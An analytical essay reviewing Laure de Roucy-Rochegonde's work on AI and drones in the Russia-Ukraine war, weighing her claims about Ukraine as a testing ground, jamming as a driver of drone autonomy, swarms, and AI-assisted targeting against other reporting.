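# Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde on AI and drones in the Russia-Ukraine war

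## Her work on the war and the claim that Ukraine is a testing ground

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde is a French political scientist who studies how armies use artificial intelligence (AI) and how states might regulate that use. Since February 2024 she has directed the Center for Geopolitics of Technology at Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, a think tank in Paris. According to her Ifri staff profile, *Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde*, she works on AI governance, international negotiations, the ethics and law of emerging technologies, and military AI, and teaches the ethics of war and arms control at two Paris universities. Her first book, *La Guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle : quand les machines prennent les armes* ("War in the age of artificial intelligence: when machines take up arms"), came out in October 2024.

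De Roucy-Rochegonde had joined Ifri in 2019 and was already working on autonomous weapons and the international talks about them when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. That May she published a general study of these weapons, *Deus ex machina* (2022), under the name Laure de Rochegonde. Ukraine became a central subject in *From Ukraine to Gaza* (2024), an article she wrote with Amélie Férey, who leads Ifri's defence research unit. The two also discussed both wars in October 2025 in a talk for a research group of Médecins Sans Frontières, *Gaza, Ukraine. How AI and drones are transforming the violence of war* (2025). In February 2026 she published a memo on the arms industry, *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads* (2026), with Alexandre Papaemmanuel, who teaches at Sciences Po. Her own article, *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre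 ?* (2026) ("Does artificial intelligence change the nature of war?"), followed in September. Most of her argument about Ukraine appears in the 2024 article, which is as much Férey's as hers, and the September 2026 article.

The small attack drones used in this war are often *first-person-view (FPV) drones*, which a pilot steers into the target while watching through the drone's camera. A *semi-autonomous drone* does part of its task alone, such as navigating or following a target, while a person chooses the target. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action; diplomats at the UN call the lethal kind "lethal autonomous weapon systems". In a *swarm*, drones exchange data and divide tasks among themselves while one operator oversees the group. *Electronic warfare* uses radio and other electromagnetic signals to disrupt, deceive or locate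 an enemy's equipment. *Jamming*, the form that matters most to drone pilots, drowns out the radio link between a drone and its operator, or the satellite signal the drone navigates by.

Much military AI is not part of a weapon. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. Its main attraction is speed. Officers speak of the *OODA loop*, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which each side tries to complete faster than the other. A system has a *human in the loop* if a person must approve each attack before it happens. That person may still approve without thinking, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly (*automation bias*). This risk has led to demands for *meaningful human control*, under which the person must have the time, information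 and power to judge an attack. States meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, to discuss whether to require such control.

### Equalization

Ukraine fights an enemy with more soldiers and weapons. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde argue that Kyiv tries to make up the difference with technology, which they call an *equalization strategy*. Ukraine relies heavily on drones, deploying them in large numbers where a richer army would send more troops and guns. Drones with cameras also collect more footage than analysts could watch, which makes AI hard to do without. They note that by 2009 American drones over Afghanistan and Iraq had recorded so many images that the CIA expected to need twenty-four years to look at them. Software that sorts this footage lets a smaller army find targets sooner, and onboard software can keep a drone on its mission after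 jamming cuts it off from its pilot.

Israel, in the same article, uses AI from the opposite position, to cement a technological superiority over Hamas that it already has.

The AI in question goes well beyond drones. Citing the Ukrainian weekly *Dzerkalo Tyzhnia*, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde list ten fields in which the Ukrainian army uses it:

- autonomy in weapons
- observation and reconnaissance
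- identifying and classifying targets
- analysing and predicting threats
- logistics and supply
- cybersecurity
- electronic warfare
- simulation and training
- the health of the troops
- help with decisions

The list is useful as a corrective to the picture of "killer robots", since nine of its ten entries are something else. It is less useful as a measure of how widely AI is used, because it includes a field whether ten thousand soldiers use AI in it or one laboratory does. The same ten items reappear in the memo by Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde as a description of Ukraine and the Middle East together, and then in de Roucy-Rochegonde's September article as a description of recent conflicts from Ukraine to Iran. Both cite the 2024 newspaper article, which covered only one army, so it would be unwise to read the repetition as fresh evidence.

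### The laboratory and its customers

The claim that Ukraine is a testing ground is primarily about a bargain between its army and technology companies. According to Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde, the bargain began in June 2022, when Alex Karp, chief executive of the American data-analysis company Palantir, went to Kyiv and offered President Volodymyr Zelensky the company's services for free. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's SpaceX, followed.

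The order is not quite right. Julien Nocetti, an associate fellow at de Roucy-Rochegonde's center, puts Microsoft's entry in February 2022. In the *Politique étrangère* interview *3 questions à Julien Nocetti* (2026), he recalls that the company detected and neutralised cyberattacks on Ukrainian networks in the first days of the war and helped move government data to its servers elsewhere in Europe. The correction matters a little because this early help was defensive and nobody was trying out a weapon, so "laboratory" is a better description of what came later.

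According to Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde, the companies gained above all data from real operations, which they had lacked and needed to make their military products more robust. Feedback from the front then let them correct those products in near real time. At the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2024, "Tested in Ukraine" had become a selling point. Helping a country under attack also helped repair the reputations of some firms, including Palantir and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company notorious for collecting billions of photographs from the internet.

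In *Transformation technologique et stratégique de la guerre*, Franke (2024) starts her own survey of drones, AI and space in Ukraine from the old and reasonable idea that wars teach armies which equipment works. Sales claims that a product is "combat proven" are shakier. They establish that somebody used the product in a war, but not how often it failed or whether the same soldiers would have done as well with something cheaper. The company that wants the contract also chooses which anecdotes to tell.

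There is better evidence that Ukraine is almost literally a "laboratory" for AI drones. *Depuis plus d'un an, l'armée ukrainienne teste en condition réelle des drones*, published by Le Grand Continent in January 2026, describes a confidential project led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, which has supplied the Ukrainian army with AI for steering drones since the winter of 2024. By January 2026, several thousand trials at the front had shown that these drones could identify and hit targets. A country at peace could not run thousands of trials on its own proving grounds against a real enemy trying to jam the drones.

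Ukrainians run much of the testing themselves. De Roucy-Rochegonde describes Brave1, a government platform that brings together hundreds of innovations that use AI. She cites a January 2026 *Le Monde* article whose headline described the platform as effective but showing its limits, though she does not discuss those limits. Kyiv has also looked for partners abroad. In *Control War Drones From Any City?*, the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported on BraveTech EU, a joint initiative that Ukraine and the European Commission launched in Rome in July 2025. Ukraine seems to be more than a site for foreign experiments. Its government invites others to test products at the front, and has good reasons to, since Ukraine gets the products early and sometimes free.

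She gives the example of Swarmer, a start-up that grew up in this setting. She writes, without giving a source for the date, that its AI-coordinated drone swarms have been in action at the front since the spring of 2024. She estimates that companies like Swarmer develop in a few months what would take a traditional arms programme a decade. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde trace the delay to the traditional model, in which the state defines a need and signs a contract, and the manufacturer works through fixed milestones. The newer companies pay for development with their own capital or investors' money, put a product in front of users, and trust that government contracts will follow. They build what they learn from combat straight into the next version of the software.

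De Roucy-Rochegonde concludes from this that the advantage now goes to whoever innovates fastest, and no longer to whoever has the largest stock. That is hard to accept as it stands, given the memo she wrote with Papaemmanuel seven months earlier. They put Ukraine's purchases of FPV drones in 2025 at up to 4.5 million, for more than $2.6 billion, or a little under $600 a drone, and compared the rate of loss to that of ammunition. The figure comes from a *L'Express* article of March 2025, so it can only have been a plan for the year. An army that plans to use up millions of drones in twelve months cares a great deal about stock. Fast innovation determines which drones are worth buying at a given time, but someone still has to build millions of them, and in the memo she and Papaemmanuel ask Europe for "smart and affordable mass".

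### Who can switch it off

The drawback for states is dependence on suppliers. De Roucy-Rochegonde says that states lose in-house skill and, in the end, sovereignty, and she asks what remains of war as an instrument of state policy if a state needs a supplier's consent to use its own means. Her example comes from the United States rather than Ukraine. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, after a dispute over the limits the company set on military use of its models. She reads this as a private company in effect vetoing a state's use of a military capability. She may be right, but the state punished the company severely, and not every supplier will want to use a veto if it brings that kind of punishment.

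Ukraine offers a stronger case, and Nocetti builds his argument on it. In *Silicon Valley and War* (2026), published in the same journal issue as her September article, he argues that the big technology companies have become decisive, independent actors in the war. He focuses on what would stop working if they left Ukraine, while she focuses on what they gain there. In the *Politique étrangère* interview, he doubts that "privatised war" is the right name for the result. Private military companies have long supplied fighters and logistics under contract, whereas Microsoft and SpaceX do no fighting but own the infrastructure on which it depends. They do this without a formal mandate, and several times since the summer of 2022 Musk's decisions alone could affect the course of operations.

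That power is direct and reaches both armies. On 4 February 2026, according to QOSHE's *How Silicon Valley is calling the shots on the battlefields of Ukraine* (2026), SpaceX changed its satellites' settings and disconnected hundreds of Starlink terminals in Russian-occupied Ukraine, cutting off Russian drones and tactical communications. The decision helped Kyiv this time, but Ukraine also depends heavily on Starlink. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in The Spectator Australia, thinks Ukraine would have "lost this war long ago" without it.

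Nocetti and de Roucy-Rochegonde are colleagues, so their agreement about a corporate veto does not count as two independent findings. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which is outside Ifri, comes to a similar view. It adds that governments helped bring this about by deregulating selectively and handing technology development to contractors, a point neither Nocetti nor de Roucy-Rochegonde stresses. Of the two views of the companies, Nocetti's seems more troubling for Ukraine. Losing a satellite network does more harm than losing a product that fails its test, because whole sectors of the front lose communications at once and soldiers cannot replace the satellites with a software update.

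### Spain in 1936, the Somme in 1916

In de Roucy-Rochegonde's work, a "testing ground" is a place to try out products, but Ukraine is also supposed to show what the next war will look like. In both articles, she bases this second sense on a comparison with the Spanish Civil War that the American strategist Peter Singer made in the magazine *Defense One* in April 2024. In that war, which began in 1936, both sides dug trenches and carried rifles while tanks, radios and aircraft were appearing on the same battlefields. The change under way became plain to everybody in the Second World War. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde report that Singer concludes we can learn more from Ukraine and Gaza about the next war than about the present one.

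The comparison with Spain rebuts the argument that nothing new can be happening in Ukraine because the soldiers are sitting in trenches. It cannot show much more than that, because it depends on hindsight. We know that tanks and aircraft were the important developments in Spain because we know what happened from 1939 onwards. Observers in Madrid in 1937 lacked that hindsight, as do observers in Ukraine today, and many wartime novelties lead nowhere.

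De Roucy-Rochegonde opens her 2024 article with the comparison and does not question it, but by 2026 she raises an objection herself. She writes that a veteran of the Somme would feel at home in Ukraine, with its artillery duels along trenches and barbed wire and its ground won metre by metre. The "kill box" along the front, where drones threaten any human presence, closely resembles the no man's land of 1916. If today's wars are so similar to yesterday's in spite of AI, she suggests, AI may lack the transforming power people attribute to it.

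The front does resemble that of 1916, but different causes can produce similar fronts. On her own description, machine guns and artillery made no man's land deadly then, while quadcopter drones are much of what makes it deadly now. That change may be due to the drones rather than to AI. A cheap quadcopter under a pilot's control can make open ground just as lethal as one with target-recognition software, so an argument about AI needs to show what the software adds. The objection therefore weakens the case for the importance of AI, which is the one she cares about, but not the case for the importance of drones.

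Evidence from the front suggests that the answer lies somewhere in between. A comment from the British defence institute RUSI, *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, describes Russian pressure as having eased from constant to intermittent, which the Ukrainians handle better than before. The speaker attributes this partly to better use of drones, but "much more of it" to better integration of drones with infantry, artillery and other tools. In the First World War, too, new weapons mattered once armies had learned to combine them with older ones, which took years.

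De Roucy-Rochegonde does not accept the objection in the end. She argues that AI changes war by changing the judgment and responsibility of the people who wage it. That may be true, but no one can test it by looking at where the front line is.

### An uneven contest

De Roucy-Rochegonde also concedes that none of the recent wars has set two sides with equal AI against each other, a limit that deserves more attention than the single sentence she gives it. Ukraine has American and European support and faces a Russia that lags in this field. Iran suffered an AI-assisted campaign in 2026 and could not respond in kind. She therefore has to imagine a war between two well-equipped powers, in which detection would trigger a response and then a counter-response, faster than any human could intervene.

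This considerably weakens the idea of Ukraine as a preview of future wars. The war can show how AI performs against jamming, mud and an enemy who adapts. But by her account, it has so far provided no evidence of how two automated forces would react to each other, the scenario that worries her most.

Much then depends on whether Russia really lags, and she gives no source for the claim that it does. Before 2022, as Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde note, Russia had a reputation as one of the most advanced powers in military AI, and in November 2021 Vladimir Putin claimed that it had more than 2,000 drones, with AI among their features. The invasion damaged that reputation. Le Rubicon's *La guerre low tech de la Russie contre l'Ukraine* (2023) found little autonomy or AI in the drones Russia had used up to then, including the KUB, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target)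 that often came up in alarmed discussions of autonomous weapons.

That was the first year of the war. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, still thought Ukraine was ahead. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she credited Ukraine's larger pool of engineers, many of whom had worked for American companies before the war, and the patriotism that had brought many of them into the army. But the lead she described was in software, and she called the contest a constant race.

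In hardware, by contrast, Russia introduced drones on fibre-optic cable in 2024 and Ukraine quickly copied them, according to an interview in International Policy Digest with Samuel Bendett, an American specialist in Russian military technology. The pilot steers through a thin cable that unwinds behind the drone, so there is no radio link to jam. These drones contain little or no AI, yet they solve one of the problems that Ukraine's AI is supposed to solve. However, Russia's drones lost their connection in February 2026 when an American company changed a setting on Starlink, which showed a serious gap in Russia's communications rather than in its AI.

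The claim that "Russia lags" is therefore too broad. There is decent evidence that Ukraine led in drone software up to early 2025 but rather little for the period since, and de Roucy-Rochegonde herself says that a new capability can be developed in a few months in this war. If the gap has narrowed, Ukraine is a better test of the next war than she allows. It would still fall short of the machine-speed duel she imagines, because Bondar saw only separate pieces of autonomy at the front in 2025, and Bondar made clear that these did not amount to fully autonomous systems.

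## How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

If Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde are right, jamming is the common cause of the separate autonomous functions that Bondar saw at the front. Ukraine's many remotely operated drones depend on radio links that the Russians can jam, and onboard AI lets a drone continue its mission when it loses the link. The more an army depends on drones and the better its enemy gets at jamming, the more it gains from drones that can operate alone for a while. The same applies to Russia, which faces Ukrainian jamming.

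Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde trace drones' vulnerability to jamming back to 2014, when the annexation of Crimea exposed it. They do not cover how jammers developed after that, although this explains a lot about the kind of autonomy that armies wanted. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) do so in *Mapping the MilTech War*, an Ifri study that draws lessons from eight groups of technologies. In 2022 Russia answered Ukraine's camera drones with jammers mounted on trucks. During 2023 the equipment shrank from several tons to between 1 and 30 kilograms, light enough to travel with a single vehicle or a few soldiers. A jammer beside the target is strongest where the drone has to go. According to the study, links often break in the last few hundred metres of an attack, although hills and buildings can also break them there without jamming.

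Ukraine loses drones in enormous numbers. *Design, Destroy, Dominate* (Tourret, 2025) puts deliveries to Ukrainian troops at about 200,000 drones a month and the average life of the most common reusable models at about five days. Le Grand Continent cites a RUSI estimate that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones never reach their targets, with jamming a major reason but not the only one. Ukraine therefore launches between two and a half and five drones for each one that arrives. Software that doubled the share of arrivals would be worth buying even if it doubled the price of the drone, because it would also save pilots' time.

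### What the pilot decides before the link breaks

Kostiuk and colleagues note that Ukrainians call any platform with basic automatic functions "autonomous", so it helps to separate four degrees of autonomy according to what a person still does.

| Degree | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Steers throughout, chooses the target, can break off at any moment | Sends pictures and obeys commands |
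| Automatic navigation | Sets the destination and chooses the target | Flies the route |
| Following a chosen target | Chooses the target and orders the attack | Keeps track of the target and steers into it |
| Selecting a target unaided | Launches the drone and sets its limits, such as an area | Searches, chooses and attacks |

The two middle rows describe semi-autonomous drones, and only the last describes an autonomous weapon.

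Suppose a pilot flies an FPV drone towards a road behind the Russian lines, sees a truck, judges it to be military, marks it on the screen and orders the attack. The picture freezes when the drone is 300 metres away. By then people have made the most important decisions: to attack in this area, to treat the truck as a lawful target, and to hit it rather than something else on the road. The machine takes over the steering, but it also has to keep track of which shape in its camera is the marked truck, which is difficult. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that basic systems follow a patch of contrast and are not trained to recognise a truck. More advanced systems recognise types of object, which helps them stay on target in a cluttered scene. If either kind starts following the car beside the truck instead, the machine has in effect changed the target, even though nobody built it to choose one.

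With a working link, the pilot could call off the attack until the last moment, for instance because the soldiers in the truck had raised their hands. If the drone flies the last 300 metres without a link, nobody makes that decision. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in about eleven seconds, so the pilot loses that much time to reconsider.

Now suppose that the link fails two kilometres out, before the pilot has seen the truck. The drone can fly to a preset point, which works for a building but not for a moving truck. Otherwise it has to turn back, or find and select a target without help. Jamming close to the target therefore creates demand for semi-autonomous drones, which follow a target the pilot has already chosen, while jamming farther away creates demand for autonomous weapons, which select their own. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde write only that the mission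 can continue, which could describe either case.

Most of what Ukraine says it is buying belongs to the first case. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a trial with seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. The drone therefore had to find the vehicle itself, but the ministry insists that a human still decides whether to strike.

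A system for shooting down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, automates a little more. According to hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds*, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says that it automates 95% of the interception. The operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and orders the strike, and the interceptor does everything else, including finding that drone again and locking onto it. The percentage is a poor measure of control, since the remaining 5% includes the choice of target. Because a Shahed carries no crew, locking onto the wrong one does little harm, whereas a mistaken lock on a road full of vehicles may kill civilians.

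### Swarms and the shortage of pilots

A drone that can finish an attack alone still needs a pilot for the rest of the flight, so an army with a million drones and ten thousand pilots can fly only ten thousand drones at a time. Swarms are meant to let one operator control many drones. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde describe drones with fast short-range links to one another and only a slow link to the operator, who may be far away and leaves the swarm to work out how to carry out its task. They give the example of the Israeli army, which used a swarm of small drones in Gaza in the spring of 2021 to locate, identify and target members of Hamas. This was apparently the first use of a swarm in combat, and the unit's commander later spoke of more than thirty successful missions.

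In her 2026 article, de Roucy-Rochegonde concludes that AI-coordinated swarms tend to replace drones flown by one operator each, which lets even the weakest actors attack with large numbers of drones. A small army or an armed group could attack from several directions at once without first training hundreds of pilots. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde add that a swarm can reassign tasks among its drones, so it keeps working when the enemy destroys some of them.

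The swarms Ukraine flies are much smaller than this suggests. Kostiuk and colleagues report that units using software from Swarmer, the start-up de Roucy-Rochegonde names, typically launch three to eight drones together, whereas military theorists tend to think of hundreds. Swarmer trained the software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions to imitate experienced pilots. Le Grand Continent reports that the company wants to make up to 100 flying, ground and naval drones work as a single unit. Soldiers at the front remain cautious about the larger formations.

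Ukraine had achieved mass with drones before it had swarms. Its companies built over two million FPV drones in 2024, nearly all designed for one pilot per drone. Cheap parts and many workshops made that possible. With three to eight drones per operator, a swarm multiplies what each pilot can do, which is valuable to a country short of soldiers, but it does not yet give a weak army mass it could not get from its factories.

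Jamming gives an army a reason to make each drone more independent, but it also makes many drones harder to coordinate. The drones in a swarm must communicate with each other, and Kostiuk and colleagues name unreliable communications as one of the main obstacles to larger groups, along with overloaded networks, higher costs and the confusion of combat. Reassigning tasks helps when the enemy shoots down one drone out of eight, but much less when a jammer disrupts the links among all eight at once.

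### A surrender to robots and a "Terminator mode"

De Roucy-Rochegonde opens the 2026 article with two events she calls technical feats, both spectacular and worrying. They involved very different degrees of autonomy.

The first is Zelensky's announcement of 13 April 2026 that Ukraine had taken an enemy position "exclusively by unmanned platforms", meaning ground robots and drones. He said that the Russians surrendered and that Ukraine sent no infantry and lost nobody. De Roucy-Rochegonde, citing *Le Figaro*, quotes him as calling this a first "in history". The official English text, the President of Ukraine's *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026), says only "in the history of this war". In it he gives no place or date for the operation and doesn't mention autonomy. He was speaking on the professional holiday of Ukraine's arms makers, and spent a good part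 of the speech promoting Ukrainian weapons and expertise to foreign partners. He also said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months and had therefore saved lives more than 22,000 times, which assumes that each mission would otherwise have killed a soldier.

404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* notes that Zelensky did not specify which operation he meant, but points to one by the National Guard's Khartiya brigade. CNN's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, describes a capture that fits his account. Two Russian soldiers surrendered to land robots and drones, and the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, says nobody fired a shot. A pilot controlled the machines from miles behind the front.

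This is remote control, the first row of the table. It shows that Ukraine can keep its soldiers away from an assault, but it isn't evidence of machines choosing whom to attack. It even counts slightly against the jamming argument, because an operation like this works only if the link holds. Its military significance is also in doubt. In The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian analyst and former security service officer, said the position was probably small and secondary, though he thought a real shift might be under way. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that most ground robots run on wheels or tracks and get stuck where infantry can climb, jump and wade, which is a reason to doubt that such assaults will soon become routine.

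The second event would belong in the last row. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a test from two years earlier in which fully autonomous drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Its source was a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, whom de Roucy-Rochegonde identifies as the drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the test reportedly took place near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after someone switched them to "Terminator mode".

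De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that Kokhanovskyy "revealed" the deaths, which treats his account as established. It is plausible but unproven, and Small Wars Journal was still writing "if confirmed" two months after the report. Kokhanovskyy makes drones, so a story about one that works without a pilot is good for his business. But he also had some reason to keep quiet, because his account contradicts what the Ministry of Defence says about humans deciding on every strike.

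If the claim is true, the machines did something cruder than "fully autonomous" suggests. A drone ordered to attack everything in an area does not have to tell a soldier from a farmer, or a tank from a tractor, because whoever drew the boundary assumed that only enemies were inside. This is technically easier than choosing targets well, but far more dangerous wherever that assumption is wrong. Such a drone also needs no link after launch, so jamming would push armies towards using it if nothing else held them back. Something apparently has, since Kostiuk and colleagues, who cover the war up to the end of 2025, about a year and a half after the alleged test, find human operators still in control of lethal decisions.

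### The cable as a rival to AI

The most serious objection to the argument that jamming pushes drones towards autonomy is the fibre-optic drone, which the pilot controls through a cable until impact, however strong the jamming. If the cable solves the problem, jamming need not lead to autonomy.

Russia was the first to act on that conclusion on a large scale. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine had experimented with fibre-optic drones from 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity, which slightly corrects Bendett's account of Ukraine copying the cable from Russia. The Russians saw the technology and stepped up production from November 2024. Their fibre-optic drones usually fly 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports give ranges of 50 or even 65. The study describes "massive use" of such drones by 2025 but gives no production total.

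The study's summary calls the contest between drones and jammers obsolete once fibre-optic cable appeared, but the chapters say only that fibre has partially neutralised electronic warfare. The cable also makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and the army still needs a pilot for every flight.

Figures for drones with AI guidance are incomplete but not negligible. Eric Schmidt's project makes the Bumblebee drone. When jamming cuts off the pilot, the Bumblebee adjusts its own course and speed and dives on a target the operator has already identified, according to Le Grand Continent. Citing a source close to the project's company, Perennial Autonomy, Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* that the company had sent Ukraine tens of thousands of its first model by April. Even 100,000 would amount to only half a month of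 drone deliveries at the rate Tourret gives. Other firms also supply AI guidance, so the true share is larger, but ordinary drones still seem to make up most of the fleet. The Ministry of Defence says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, which shows rapid growth but, without a starting number, little about scale.

AI and fibre-optic cable spread on drones together. If jamming were the only reason for using AI, armies should have lost interest in it once they could buy cable by the kilometre. One explanation is that fibre is too heavy and its reach too limited for some missions, which would leave jamming as the main cause. The other is that AI has advantages over cable that don't depend on jamming. Le Grand Continent mentions that pilots are expensive to train, are in danger because they have to work near the front, and mostly cannot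 fly their missions during the twelve to fourteen hours of darkness on a winter's day, because few drones have night vision. Kostiuk and colleagues add that even modest aiming software hits moving vehicles more often than a pilot working by hand.

It is harder to say which explanation matters more, since nobody has published a breakdown of why units choose one drone over another. Kostiuk and colleagues lean towards jamming as the explanation for current uses of AI. They describe AI in this war as mainly "an enabler rather than an independent decision-maker": it steers a drone through the last part of its flight, corrects its route or follows a target, especially where jamming disrupts communications. This supports Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde's view that jamming pushes drones towards autonomy, but to a much more limited degree. Their colleagues' study, however, predicts in its chapter on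 drones that the advantage will go to whichever side first uses AI on a mass scale, up to and including automated decisions.

Jamming pushes drones towards autonomy, but mostly towards the third row of the table, where the machine follows what a person chose. An army needs a further reason to move to the fourth row, such as too few pilots, too many targets, or jamming so far forward that the pilot never sees the target. That move would take relatively little new technology, because the Bumblebee's software already identifies possible targets and the operator picks from them. Rozouvan's source says the company deliberately stopped there because it does not support fully autonomous selection of targets.

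## AI in intelligence and targeting, and the human check on it

Officers in headquarters, like a Bumblebee's operator, choose from targets that software suggests, but their software draws on data from thousands of sensors. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde trace this data from the sensor to the officer who decides whether to open fire, and argue that the officer's decision is becoming a formality. Their account of the data draws largely on Ukraine, but their evidence about the officer's decision comes from Gaza.

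### From pictures to targets

Drones, satellites, ground photographs and social media posts supply the images, many of them taken by civilians. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, anyone with a smartphone carries a sensor that can broadcast faster than the armed forces can, and armies now process what people post on TikTok, X and Telegram.

If a villager posts a photo of a missile launcher beside a petrol station, image-recognition software can identify the type of launcher, match the petrol station to a satellite image to get the coordinates, and search that morning's drone footage for the same vehicle. Each picture is incomplete, since the photo has no coordinates, the satellite image may be hours old and the drone may have filmed only a shape under a net. Together they give a type of weapon, a place and a time, and the software can add the launcher to a list of recommended targets. An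 officer then decides whether to attack. The same process can also use radar signatures, radio emissions and "patterns of life", the habits that help to identify a particular person.

The twenty-four years' worth of video that American drones had collected by 2009 is small compared with what the Ukrainian army now handles. DELTA, the army's shared digital map and command software, carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), and soldiers add more than 8 million objects to the map each month. If the average stream lasts only ten minutes, one person would need seventeen months of nonstop viewing to watch a single day's video. An AI platform called Avengers therefore searches the streams for enemy equipment.

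AI can save a great deal of labour, which gives an army short of soldiers a strong reason to use it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the saving at 99% for some of the work, such as extracting intelligence from sound and text. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes a US army corps that used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to match with twenty people what had taken more than two thousand in the Iraq war.

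### What Skykit does without a connection

Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde's main examples from Ukraine are two Palantir products. MetaConstellation uses commercial data, including satellite images, to give a nearly live picture of a battlefield. Bergengruen (2024), in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, which they cite, explains that Palantir's software adds classified data from Ukraine and its allies. Officials then use the result to pass enemy positions to commanders or decide on a strike.

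Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Bergengruen that the company's software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Armed Force use Skykit Palantir*, which relays a report in *L'Express*, he claims only part of the targeting. Karp, who sells the software, gives no method of counting in either version. Ukraine's government does confirm that the tools matter. In May 2026, according to the newsletter Events in Ukraine, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov listed the analysis of Russian air attacks, the processing of intelligence and the planning of strikes deep inside Russia among the results of working with Palantir.

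The second product, Skykit, is a portable kit for units at the front. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde write that it develops strike plans "that can be carried out without contact with the chain of command". If so, Ukraine would already have removed at least the part of the human check that falls to commanders above the kit's users.

The manufacturer's description does not support this. According to Palantir (2023), the kit contains a rugged laptop, batteries, a satellite internet terminal, a drone and a small camera, and it can run target-detection models without an internet connection. In the company's example, an artillery unit 50 miles from a target orders satellite images, and headquarters reviews them as they arrive. The unit then turns on its Starlink terminal for less than two minutes to download five of them, because a short connection gives the enemy less radio signal to detect. Palantir's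 *Skykit* (2023), a near-identical sheet, states that its data are notional, so the example shows only how the company expects customers to use the kit, with headquarters reviewing the images, and not how Ukrainians use it.

The word "autonomous" may have caused the confusion. Militarnyi calls Skykit a fully autonomous reconnaissance centre, apparently because it brings its own power, sensors and satellite link. Being able to work without a network does not give a unit permission to fire without orders. A commander can give that permission in advance, but could do the same for a crew without such equipment.

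Clearview's facial recognition has less to do with targeting than its place in the article suggests. Bergengruen reports that about 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies had used it to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, which fits the "hundreds of thousands" that Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde mention. The officials told her they did this to link soldiers to evidence of war crimes. They also used it to find Ukrainian collaborators, where a false match could seriously harm a civilian. They gave no false-match rate.

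### Twenty seconds in Gaza

De Roucy-Rochegonde describes in her 2026 article how the human check weakens. Data arrive faster than people can absorb them, so officers have less time for each decision. They know what kinds of intelligence the system uses, such as intercepted calls or satellite images, but not which items led it to a particular target. Even its designers often cannot explain the result, which engineers call the "black box" problem. Officers also assume that the machine has processed far more information than they could, so they tend to endorse its choice. The human in the loop keeps only what she calls residual control, which in practice is little more than a veto.

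An officer's veto is still a real power, but using it requires a reason, and an opaque system hides most of the possible reasons. The Modern War Institute's *Designing lethal decisions* supports her view, arguing that a human override at the last stage is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors because that is when there is the least time and the poorest information.

Most of the evidence concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that the magazine *+972* described in April 2024. Lavender estimated the probability that a person in Gaza belonged to an armed group by comparing that person's communications with those of known members. According to GRIP (2025), it helped produce a list of 37,000 potential targets in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. A second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed person came home, where their family might also be.

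Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde write that officers spent just twenty seconds verifying each person, although the system had a reported error rate of 10%. But Meron Rapoport, the journalist they quote, whose magazine worked on the investigation, said the checks took "not more than twenty seconds in some cases". The figure therefore describes only the quickest checks, and nobody has given an average.

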